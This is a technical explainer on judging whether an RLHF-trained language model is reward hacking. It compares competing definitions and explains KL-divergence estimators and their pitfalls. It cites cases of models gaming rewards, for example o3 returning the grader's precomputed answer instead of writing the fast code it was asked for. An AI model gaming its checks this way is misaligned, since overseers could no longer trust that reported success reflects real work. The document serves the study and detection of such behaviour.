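# Judging whether a trained policy is reward hacking: divergence from a reference policy and the tests that confirm it

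## What has to be shown before a policy is called reward hacking

Reward hacking happens when a machine learning system earns a high score on its training objective without doing what its designers wanted that score to measure. Language models can learn to do this during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the first widely used chat assistants. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model until it can follow instructions. They then collect human judgements about which of two responses is better and use them to train a reward model, a second network that assigns a single number to any pair of prompt and response. In the last step, a reinforcement learning algorithm samples responses from the language model, scores them with the reward model and makes the high-scoring ones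 more likely. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also train on rewards computed by a program, such as one that runs unit tests, and some of the evidence about reward hacking comes from that setting.

A policy here is a language model, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The reference policy is usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The proxy reward is the reward model's score. It stands in for the true reward, the quality the designers want, which nobody observes directly.

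Reward models learn only from comparisons. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes in detail, the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding ten to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so a proxy reward of 16 is meaningful only in comparison with another score from the same reward model.

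The reinforcement learning step maximizes this quantity:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the training distribution $\rho$, $y$ is a response from the policy $\pi$ under training, $r$ is the reward model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty the policy may drift far from the fine-tuned model and exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

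The distance in the second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

To calculate the reverse KL divergence, one draws responses from the trained policy, finds how many times likelier each is under the trained policy than under the reference policy, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. It is called reverse KL because the average is over the trained policy's responses. Forward KL averages over the reference policy's responses and generally gives a different number.

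### Movement, misspecification and exploitation

People who worry about a large KL divergence often conflate three separate claims: that the policy has moved, that the reward is misspecified, and that the policy exploits the misspecification. In an invented example, the reference policy answers some prompt with a short answer 80% of the time and a long one 20% of the time, and training swaps the two probabilities. The reverse KL is $0.8\ln 4 + 0.2\ln\tfrac14$, or about 0.83 nats. The reward model gives long answers higher scores, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes among its examples of reward hacking.

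Suppose the long answer contains the working the user needs, and the reward model ranks every possible response as the designers would. In that case, the policy has diverged from the reference policy even though nothing is wrong with the reward.

Suppose the reward model would also give a high score to three hundred words of padding. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines misspecification as the proxy's failure to preserve the order in which the true reward ranks responses, so this reward model is misspecified. But the policy never writes the padding. Its long answer still includes the working, so it has moved away from the reference policy under a flawed reward without exploiting the flaw.

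A policy begins to exploit the reward when its longer answers only add padding to the shorter ones. Training has then shifted probability towards worse responses that score higher, which is what Wang and colleagues mean by reward hacking.

The KL divergence is 0.83 nats in all three cases. It has to be, since the formula contains no reward, proxy or true.

Real cases can be harder to classify. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, recounts OpenAI's explanation of why several of its models kept mentioning goblins. The company had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" persona, and it scored outputs with goblins and similar creatures above comparable outputs without them. Models trained on it learned to mention such creatures. Both misspecification and exploitation are fairly clear here. Whether the answers became worse overall is a separate question, and published definitions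 differ on whether it matters.

### Competing definitions

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offered the first formal definition. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average reward a policy earns. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$, within whatever set of policies is under consideration, such that

$$J_{\mathrm{proxy}}(\pi)<J_{\mathrm{proxy}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\mathrm{true}}(\pi)>J_{\mathrm{true}}(\pi').$$

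Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic, then cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, but the owner would prefer the other two, so the pair is hackable. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom equally, no choice of rooms produces such a reversal.

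That second result depends on the robot either cleaning a room or not. Skalse and colleagues proved that once policies may act at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The argument is short when a policy can mix two others. Suppose two non-constant rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders. Then some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both, and flipping a weighted coin between them gives a mixture at any level of reward in between. Any other policy ties with one mixture under the first reward and with one mixture under the second. If those two mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them scores higher than the policy under one reward and lower under the other, which contradicts the assumption. So the two mixtures are the same for every policy, and the two rewards produce the same ranking.

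A learned reward model will almost never match the true reward closely enough to rule out hacking under this definition, so nearly every RLHF run starts with a hackable pair of reward functions. Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict". It treats both directions of disagreement alike, so it counts even complicated behaviour with low proxy reward and high true reward that training would never find. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

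Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, moved the definition from the pair of rewards to the trained policy. They set two conditions. The proxy must correlate positively with the true reward on what the reference policy does. And the policy that training has optimized for the proxy must earn less true reward than the reference policy:

$$J_{\mathrm{true}}(\pi)<J_{\mathrm{true}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

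The correlation condition excludes proxies that were never reasonable targets, such as the negative of the true reward, even though training on them lowers the true reward. The threshold excludes policies that are mediocre but no worse than the reference policy, since they have not obviously hacked anything. One test case is a traffic simulator that uses average speed as a proxy for short commutes. The two are correlated under ordinary human driving. When trained to increase average speed, however, the autonomous cars learned to block the on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic moving but left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

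It is debatable whether the reference policy is the right baseline. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026), which studies several rewards combined into one, compares the proxy's best policy with any alternative that scores lower on the proxy and higher on the true reward. A policy can beat its reference and still fail that comparison. In one of the paper's runs, Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, was trained on correctness plus a bonus for brevity. It answered a remainder problem incorrectly in 8 tokens, while a version trained on correctness alone answered it correctly in 205. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) instead sets the line between beneficial and detrimental at the value that results when nobody deploys an agent. For someone judging a training run, the reference policy is more practical than either alternative because it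 exists and can produce responses for comparison.

Much empirical work looks for reward hacking in single responses rather than in averages. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines it as the discovery of "an effective but unintended way to obtain reward", with no condition on overall quality. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reports hacking in 0.7% of attempts by OpenAI's o3 on one large set of software tasks, and in every attempt at one task from another set. In one example, o3 was supposed to write fast graphics-processor code but submitted a program that found the answer the grader had already computed and returned it.

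Such counts leave out the training reward, and *confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that they measure something else. The post distinguishes misspecified-reward exploitation, where training reinforces unwanted behaviour because the reward function rewards it, from task gaming, where a model cheats on a task given in its prompt. Misspecified-reward exploitation depends on the model, its training reward and the true reward together, so nobody can diagnose it from behaviour alone. METR concedes in a footnote that the models it evaluates receive no reward for their scores, and takes the cheating as evidence of what training had rewarded. That inference is plausible but not certain, since the post points out that training on documents about reward hacking can also induce task gaming. To reach a verdict on a particular training run, someone has to score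 the suspicious responses with the reward that the run used.

### One run and several verdicts

The RLHF experiment in *Correlated Proxies* produces a policy that the definitions classify differently. Laidlaw and colleagues used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger, more robust one as the gold reward, an independent and more trusted measure that stands in for the true reward. They trained with five random seeds per setting and reported medians. The reference policy earned a gold reward of 16.37. Training without any penalty lowered it to 9.16. Training with the usual KL penalty, at the best strength they tried, raised it to 16.81, with a standard deviation of 0.27 across seeds. The gain is modest, and picking the best strength inflates it somewhat.

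Almost anyone would say the unpenalized policy is reward hacking. The penalized policy is harder to judge. Its average rose, but according to the same paper, policies trained with a KL penalty may still produce nonsensical text, because the penalty grows only slowly as a response becomes less likely under the reference policy. For example, two in a hundred of its responses could be nonsense with a high proxy reward.

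| Definition | What it judges | Verdict on the penalized policy | Proof it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues | The pair of rewards | The pair is hackable; no verdict on this policy | Two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | The policy's average | Not hacking | Positive correlation on the reference policy's responses, and average true reward below the reference policy's |
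| Li and colleagues | The proxy's best policy | No verdict, since the penalty keeps this policy away from the proxy's optimum | A better alternative that the proxy scores lower |
| Response-level usage | Each response | Hacking, in two responses out of a hundred | A rule for what counts as an exploit, and responses that meet it |

The unpenalized policy and the reference policy already form the pair that the first row requires. We can infer little from this pair about the penalized policy, which came from the same two rewards and was better on average than the model it started from.

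Proof that an individual response is a hack depends heavily on the labelling rule, even though this kind of proof looks easiest to get. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) includes a task with a word limit and a reward deliberately designed to favour responses that exceed it, and labels every response over the limit a hack. The word count is indisputable, but the rule also catches answers that run long by accident, including those from a model that was never trained on that reward. Other cases require judgement. METR describes runs in which the model wrongly assumed that the answers to a programming contest were available and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as hacking but acknowledged that it may not be cheating, since there were no answers to read. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) addresses such ambiguity by defining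 hacking narrowly for each environment. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that any report of reward hacking state its unit of analysis, the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed.

### Necessary, sufficient and suggestive evidence

Evidence is necessary for hacking if hacking cannot occur without it. When necessary evidence is missing, the policy is in the clear. Evidence is sufficient if it cannot occur without hacking, and finding it settles the matter. Most test results are neither, and only shift the odds. How far they do so depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the policy is hacking divided by its probability if the policy is not:

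$$\text{odds after the test}=\text{odds before the test}\times\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{hacking})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{no hacking})}$$

Suppose one run in five involves hacking, and a warning sign appears in 60% of hacking runs and 20% of clean ones. The likelihood ratio is 3, so seeing the sign raises the odds of hacking from 1:4 to 3:4, and the probability from 20% to about 43%. If the sign doesn't appear, the probability drops to about 11%.

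Hackability, as Skalse and colleagues define it, is necessary for reward hacking but not sufficient. They write that an unhackable pair of proxy and true rewards guarantees that no hacking will occur, but that a hackable pair is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Hackability is also close to useless as a test, because almost every learned reward is hackable, whether or not the policy hacks it, so the likelihood ratio is near 1.

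Whether reward hacking requires KL divergence from the reference policy depends on the definition. If a policy must earn less true reward than the reference policy to count, some divergence is necessary, because policies with the same response probabilities earn the same true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues bound how much divergence a given loss of true reward requires. If any exploiting response counts, no divergence is necessary, because the reference policy may already have padded its answers. Divergence is not sufficient under either definition, as in the 0.83-nat example above.

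A policy nearly meets the definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies* if its true reward falls below the reference policy's while its proxy reward rises. Only the correlation between the two rewards is left to check. If the proxy reward falls too, training probably broke down. But nobody measures true reward. In the RLHF experiment, the figures of 16.37 and 9.16 came from a reward model, and Laidlaw and colleagues chose not to train a policy directly on that model because they had found that enough optimization could hack it too. A seven-point drop on such a measure is strong evidence, but a half-point drop with a seed-to-seed spread of 0.27 is much weaker.

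## Measuring the distance from the reference policy

The example with a short and a long answer had only two possible responses, so its 0.83 nats came from an exact sum. A real language model has too many possible responses to sum over, so any KL divergence quoted for it is an estimate from samples. Mistakes in the sampling can look like drift from the reference policy.

### The procedure

Lambert reduces the calculation to a few lines of code, but someone judging a training run has a few more decisions to make.

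1. Choose the reference checkpoint. Some developers use an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning instead of the instruction-tuned model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, mention a training method that replaces the reference policy periodically, and each replacement sends the logged divergence back to zero. For a verdict on a whole run, use the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began.
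2. Choose the prompts and the sampling settings. Training prompts show the drift that the penalty acted on, and held-out prompts show whether the drift carries over. Sample at temperature 1 with no truncation, so that responses follow the policy's own probabilities.
3. Draw responses from the trained policy, and record the log-probability of every token under both policies.
4. For each response, add up the differences between the two log-probabilities. Then average over responses and prompts.
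5. Report the uncertainty. Responses to one prompt tend to resemble each other, so base the standard error on the spread between prompts. With 256 prompts whose averages have a standard deviation of 8 nats, the standard error is 0.5 nats.

### Per response or per token

A model's probability for a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the log-ratio for the response is the sum of the token log-ratios. If training lengthens responses from 100 tokens to 500, a policy that diverges by 0.02 nats at every token goes from 2 nats per response to 10, even though its divergence per token has not changed.

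Li and colleagues therefore divide the average log-ratio per response by the average number of generated tokens, which lets them compare policies whose responses differ greatly in length. But the per-token figure can mislead too. In the earlier example, training changed only how often the policy gives each of two fixed answers, so the per-response divergence is 0.83 nats however long the answers are. If the answers have 50 and 300 tokens, the trained policy averages 250 tokens per response and the per-token figure is 0.0033 nats. If the longer answer has 900 tokens instead, the per-token figure falls to 0.0011 nats, although the per-response divergence is unchanged.

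Very short responses have the opposite effect. If a 9-token reply and a 300-token reply both have a log-ratio of 27 nats, their per-response figures are identical, but the short one has 3 nats per token and the long one 0.09. The per-token figure also depends on the averaging method. For a 10-token response and a 490-token response, each with a log-ratio of 5 nats, pooling all the tokens gives 0.02 nats per token, while averaging the two responses' own rates gives 0.26. It is safest to report the per-response figure, the pooled per-token figure and the mean length together.

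### Estimators

Let $r$ be the reference policy's probability for a sampled response (or token) divided by the trained policy's. The procedure above averages

$$k_1=-\log r.$$

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is exactly the reverse KL divergence. Single values are negative whenever the sampled response is likelier under the reference policy, and they vary a lot. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, reduced the variation by adding a term whose average is known to be zero. Over the trained policy's responses, $r$ averages one:

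$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)=1.$$

So $r-1$ averages zero, and adding it to $k_1$ leaves the expected value alone:

$$k_3=r-1-\log r.$$

Since $\log r$ never exceeds $r-1$, $k_3$ is never negative. Schulman also describes $k_2=\tfrac12(\log r)^2$, which is biased, though only slightly when the policies are close. Suppose the trained policy gives two answers with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, and the reference policy with probabilities 0.25 and 0.75:

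| | First answer | Second answer | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $k_1$ | 0.693 | −0.405 | 0.144 | 0.549 |
| $k_2$ | 0.240 | 0.082 | 0.161 | 0.079 |
| $k_3$ | 0.193 | 0.095 | 0.144 | 0.049 |

Both $k_1$ and $k_3$ average 0.144 nats, the true divergence. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of that takes about 1,460 samples with $k_1$ and 12 with $k_3$.

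Schulman found a similar gap between $k_1$ and $k_3$ when estimating the divergence between two normal distributions 0.005 nats apart. The standard deviation of $k_1$ was 20 times the true divergence, while that of $k_3$ was 1.42 times. At 0.5 nats, the ratios were much closer, at 2 for $k_1$ and 1.7 for $k_3$. He concluded that $k_3$ appeared to be strictly better than $k_2$, and many RLHF libraries adopted $k_3$.

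The advantage of $k_3$ over $k_1$ can reverse when the trained policy rarely gives an answer that the reference policy often gives. Suppose the trained probabilities of two answers are 0.99 and 0.01, and the reference probabilities are both 0.5. The true divergence is 0.637 nats. For the rare answer, $r$ is 50 and $k_3$ is about 45, so a single rare sample dominates the average, and the standard deviation of $k_3$ is ten times that of $k_1$. A hundred samples have a 37% chance of missing the rare answer. If they miss it, $k_3$ gives 0.188 nats, less than a third of the true value, while $k_1$ gives 0.683.

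*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) reports this problem in a real model. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early language model, to write positive film reviews, and measured its divergence from the original on 512 prompts. With one response per prompt, $k_1$ gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while $k_3$, applied to whole responses, gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The problem came from negative reviews, which the original model often wrote but the tuned model almost never did. $k_3$ is unbiased in theory, and Amini and colleagues attribute its lower estimate to numerical instability. Training software usually applies $k_3$ token by token, where the ratios are less extreme, but a token that the tuned model has almost stopped using can still cause the same problem.

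Their own estimator uses a standard statistical technique called Rao–Blackwellization. At each position in a sampled response, it replaces the log-ratio of the token that happened to come up with the exact KL divergence between the two policies' next-token distributions:

$$\widehat{D}_{\mathrm{RB}}=\sum_t\sum_{v}\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

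Here $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary and $y_{<t}$ is the response so far. The estimator averages over every possible next token, so the only remaining noise comes from which prefixes $y_{<t}$ are sampled. In the two-answer example, where a response is a single choice, it returns 0.144 every time. Amini and colleagues prove that the estimator is unbiased and that its variance is never higher than that of $k_1$. On the film reviews it cut the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11, about as much as doubling the number of samples would. It adds little computation, because both models calculate these probabilities anyway. For a one-off measurement, this is the best default among the estimators here, provided the software keeps the full next-token distributions.

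### A good reading can be a bad penalty

Training also uses the same formulas as penalties. They then need the right gradient rather than the right average value needed for measurement, because the gradient determines the direction and strength with which a penalty changes the policy's parameters.

Developers can apply the penalty by subtracting the estimate from the reward as a fixed number, or by adding it to the loss and differentiating it. Automatic differentiation treats the sampled responses as fixed, so the second method ignores how changing the policy changes which responses it produces. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared both methods for $k_1$ and $k_3$, training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. The table shows their results beside the gradients for the 0.5/0.5 example, in which raising the first answer's probability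 increases the true divergence at a rate of 1.099.

| Penalty | Gradient in the example | Unbiased gradient? | Training, as Shah and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | 1.099 | Yes | Stable |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 0 | No | Unstable |
| $k_3$ in the reward | 0.099 | No | Collapse |
| $k_3$ in the loss | 1.000 | No | Stable |

With $k_1$ in the loss, its gradient doesn't depend on the reference policy and is only noise that averages zero. Liu, Liu and colleagues trained a smaller model this way, and its learning curves were nearly the same as those of a run with no penalty. Shah and colleagues saw instability at some penalty strengths and think the added noise may explain it.

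With $k_3$ in the reward, the gradient can have the wrong sign. In the 0.99/0.01 example, the correct gradient is 4.6, but the $k_3$ penalty gives −44.9, which pushes the policy further from the reference. Shah and colleagues saw partial or complete collapse at every penalty strength they tried.

GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, puts $k_3$ in the loss. Training this way was stable, probably because the gradient of $k_3$ in the loss is that of a token-level forward KL. But models trained with $k_1$ in the reward scored higher. At the weakest penalty, Qwen scored an average of 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on science questions from outside the training domain.

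Liu, Liu and colleagues point out that the KL penalty in GRPO pulls too weakly on responses that have become much more likely than they were under the reference policy. The correct pull is proportional to $-\log r$, where $r$ is the response's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the trained policy, and it keeps growing as the response becomes more likely. GRPO puts the $k_3$ estimate of the divergence in the loss, which makes the pull $1-r$, and this never exceeds 1. For a response that training has made $e^{10}$ times more likely, the correct value is 10 and the GRPO value is just under 1. A KL penalty in the training configuration is therefore poor evidence that the policy stayed close to the reference. It is better to measure the divergence again on fresh responses, especially after asynchronous training, in which slightly outdated copies of the policy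 generate the samples.

### Direction and choice of divergence

Everything so far has estimated reverse KL. Forward KL averages over the reference policy's responses instead. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each policy with the equal mixture of the two, $m=\tfrac12(\pi+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and averages the two results:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,m).$$

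The chi-squared divergence averages squared relative changes in probability:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-1\right)^2\right].$$

The next table applies all four to invented cases. In the first two, the trained policy uses a new trick in 5% of its responses and otherwise behaves as before. The reference policy would have produced the trick once in a million responses in the first case and once in a trillion in the second. In the third case, the reference policy splits its responses equally between two styles, and the trained policy uses one of them only once in a million responses.

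| Divergence | New trick, one in a million | New trick, one in a trillion | Abandoned style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.49 | 1.18 | 0.69 |
| Forward KL | 0.05 | 0.05 | 6.21 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Chi-squared | 2,500 | 2.5 billion | 1.0 |

Forward KL barely changes between the first two columns because the reference policy's responses almost never contain the trick. Its ordinary responses are each 5% less likely under the trained policy, so the average log-ratio is about $-\log 0.95$, or 0.05 nats. Li and colleagues prove that if a policy moves a share $\varepsilon$ of its probability to a new behaviour and keeps the rest in proportion, forward KL cannot exceed $-\log(1-\varepsilon)$, whatever that behaviour is. Reverse KL has no such bound, because the trained policy does produce the trick and each instance adds its full log-ratio. In their simulation with normal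 distributions, moving 5% of the probability to a new cluster six standard deviations from the old centre gave a forward KL of 0.05 and a reverse KL of 0.70.

Forward KL is a better measure of abandoned behaviour than reverse KL, which cannot rise much above $\log 2$ when a policy drops half of its repertoire and keeps the rest in proportion. Jensen–Shannon divergence responds to both new and abandoned behaviour but never exceeds $\log 2$, and like forward KL it cannot distinguish a slightly unusual trick from an extremely unusual one. Chi-squared divergence separates those two cases most sharply, but it is hard to estimate because a few extreme ratios can make up nearly the whole value. Laidlaw and colleagues use it in their bound on lost true reward to compare occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy visits each state and takes each action. Reverse KL is the natural first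 measurement for a suspected exploit, and forward KL is a useful second one if the policy may also have lost some behaviour.

### Best-of-n as a yardstick

Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. It needs no training, and under certain conditions its reverse KL from the reference policy has a simple formula:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

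We can derive the divergence for best-of-$n$ sampling by replacing each response's reward with its quantile $u$ among the reference policy's responses. The quantile of a single draw is uniform between 0 and 1, and that of the best of $n$ draws has density $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence is the average of $\log(nu^{n-1})$ over that density. Since $\log u$ averages $-1/n$, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 0.64 nats for $n=4$ and 1.84 for $n=16$.

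The argument requires rewards that vary continuously and a different reward for every response. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that the formula is in general only an upper bound, although several earlier papers assumed it was exact. Tied rewards and repeated responses make the selection less effective. If the reference policy gives two answers with equal probability, best-of-2 gives the better one 75% of the time, which is a divergence of 0.13 nats, while the formula gives 0.19. The divergence in this example can never exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, however large $n$ is, while the formula grows without limit. The bound is likely to be loose for prompts with only a few plausible answers and tighter for long, open-ended writing.

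Mroueh derives matching bounds for other divergences. For $n=16$, chi-squared divergence is at most 7.3 and forward KL is at most 12.2 nats. Forward KL is large because best-of-16 almost never returns the low-scoring responses that the reference policy often gives.

By this formula, a policy 30 nats from its reference is as far away as best-of-n with about 29 trillion draws per prompt, which is too many for anyone to reach that distance by selection.

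### Faults that look like drift

The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* teaching slides say that a very large KL during training usually means a bug or a broken model. It makes sense to rule out faulty measurement before suspecting the policy.

Temperature mismatches are a common source of error in measured divergence. Suppose training has not changed a policy, which gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Sampling at temperature 0.5 sharpens these to 0.84 and 0.16. If the software records the sharpened probabilities for the trained policy and the ordinary ones for the reference policy, it reports a divergence of 0.057 nats per token when the true value is zero. Over 500 such tokens, the error adds up to 28 nats.

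Truncated sampling can push the estimate the other way. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, a guide for users of its training library, warns that top-k sampling, which allows only the $k$ most likely tokens, can produce negative KL values. Suppose the trained probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the reference probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, and the sampler always takes the most likely token. Then $k_1$ equals −0.154 every time, although the true divergence is 0.023 nats. A few negative values are normal, but a clearly negative average over many responses means something is wrong.

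The $k_3$ estimator hides this symptom. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* explains that the formula stays non-negative on tokens from any source but estimates KL only if the tokens came from the stated distribution. In the example above, it returns a plausible 0.013 nats. A better check is the average of $r$, which should be close to one but is 1.17 here. This check works best token by token, because a few huge ratios can dominate the average over whole responses.

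Many training systems generate text with one program and compute probabilities with another, and the two can disagree slightly because of rounding or different settings. Random disagreements mostly cancel out, but a consistent error of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 1,000 tokens. Using the wrong chat template (the fixed markup that separates the user's message from the model's reply) can cause a larger error. If only the reference policy receives the wrong markup, its probabilities for ordinary replies may fall, and the measured divergence will then include a difference that training did not cause.

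Running the reference policy through the whole pipeline in place of the trained one exposes both faults, since the result should be zero. The test does not catch bad sampling when one program scores both policies with the same settings, because every log-ratio is then zero whichever tokens were sampled. It also misses a template that is wrong for both policies, in which case the measured divergence may be real but describes behaviour on prompts that no user will send.

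An estimate from too few samples can miss drift or overstate it. If a policy uses an exploit once in 1,000 responses, a sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none. If the reference policy would produce that exploit once in a trillion responses, its log-ratio is 20.7 nats, and it contributes 0.02 nats to the true average. In a sample of 200 responses, the exploit contributes nothing if it is absent and 0.10 nats, five times too much, if it appears once.

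## What a small divergence rules out

A policy cannot adopt a new exploit without changing its response probabilities, so a low KL divergence limits how much reward hacking training can have introduced. The limit is strict for exploits that have become common but weak for rare exploits, exploits on only a few prompts, and habits the reference policy already had.

### How common a new exploit can be

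Suppose someone labels every response as an exploit or not. If the reference policy exploits at rate $q$ and the trained policy at a higher rate $p$, then the divergence per response satisfies

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\;\ge\; p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The right-hand side is the KL divergence between the two policies' labels. The inequality holds because replacing responses with a coarser description never increases KL divergence. This is the data-processing inequality, which Mroueh uses to derive the best-of-n bounds. The two sides are equal if training multiplies the probabilities of all exploiting responses by one factor and those of all other responses by another. Any further change, such as in tone or length, adds to the divergence. The bound also holds when $p$ and $q$ are averages over many prompts.

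If an exploit's rate rises from 1% to 50%, the divergence must be at least $0.5\ln 50+0.5\ln(0.5/0.99)$, or 1.61 nats, so a reliable measurement of 0.5 nats rules out that increase. If the rate rises from one in a million to 1%, the minimum is only 0.082 nats, or about 0.00016 nats per token over 500 tokens. In the earlier example, the measurement on 256 prompts had a standard error of 0.5 nats, about six times this minimum.

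Solving the inequality for $p$ gives the highest exploit rate that a given reading allows:

| KL per response (nats) | Reference rate 1% | Reference rate one in a million | Reference rate one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 36% | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 100% | 76% | 39% |

A divergence of 10 nats over 500 tokens averages only 0.02 nats per token, but a policy with that divergence could still exploit the reward in most of its responses.

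The table requires an estimate of $q$, and an estimate that is too low makes the ceiling too low. The reference policy's probability for a single exploiting response underestimates $q$, because $q$ covers every wording of the exploit. It is safer to sample responses from the reference policy and count the exploits. If 3,000 responses contain none, $q$ is probably below 0.1%, and a measured divergence of 0.1 nats then allows the trained policy's exploit rate to be up to 3.7%.

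If $q$ is exactly zero, any use of the exploit makes the divergence infinite. A finite KL divergence therefore rules out any behaviour that is impossible under the reference policy, which *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) counts as an advantage over some alternatives. But a language model gives almost every string some probability, so this rules out very little in practice. The paper also considers a reference policy that is an idealized imitator of humans, and concludes that the divergence that can safely be allowed grows extremely slowly as more training data improves the imitation.

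### How far the average reward can move

KL divergence also limits changes in average reward. If a reward lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$, then

$$\big|J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big|\;\le\; R_{\max}\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) applies this limit to a softened form of best-of-n, but the limit follows from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, and holds for any policy.

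Most reward models have no maximum score. For these, Mroueh gives a limit that depends on how often the reference policy's responses earn extreme rewards. A reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma$ if its extremes are, roughly speaking, no more common than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. In that case

$$\big|J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{2\sigma^2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

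The proof starts from a general fact about KL divergence. For any positive number $\lambda$,

$$\lambda\big(J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)\le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,e^{\lambda(r-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}))}.$$

For a sub-Gaussian reward, the last term is at most $\lambda^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $\lambda$ and minimizing the right-hand side over $\lambda$ gives the limit on increases, and the same argument for the negated reward gives the limit on decreases. A policy can reach the limit when the reward is normally distributed, so raising the average reward by one standard deviation takes at least 0.5 nats.

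Applied to the true reward, these inequalities limit how far training can have lowered its average. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, a divergence of 0.02 nats means the average can have fallen by at most 0.1. At 2 nats the limit is 1, which is the whole scale, so the inequality rules nothing out. As Mroueh points out, the sub-Gaussian version has a further problem, because one can examine the extremes of the proxy reward but not those of the true reward.

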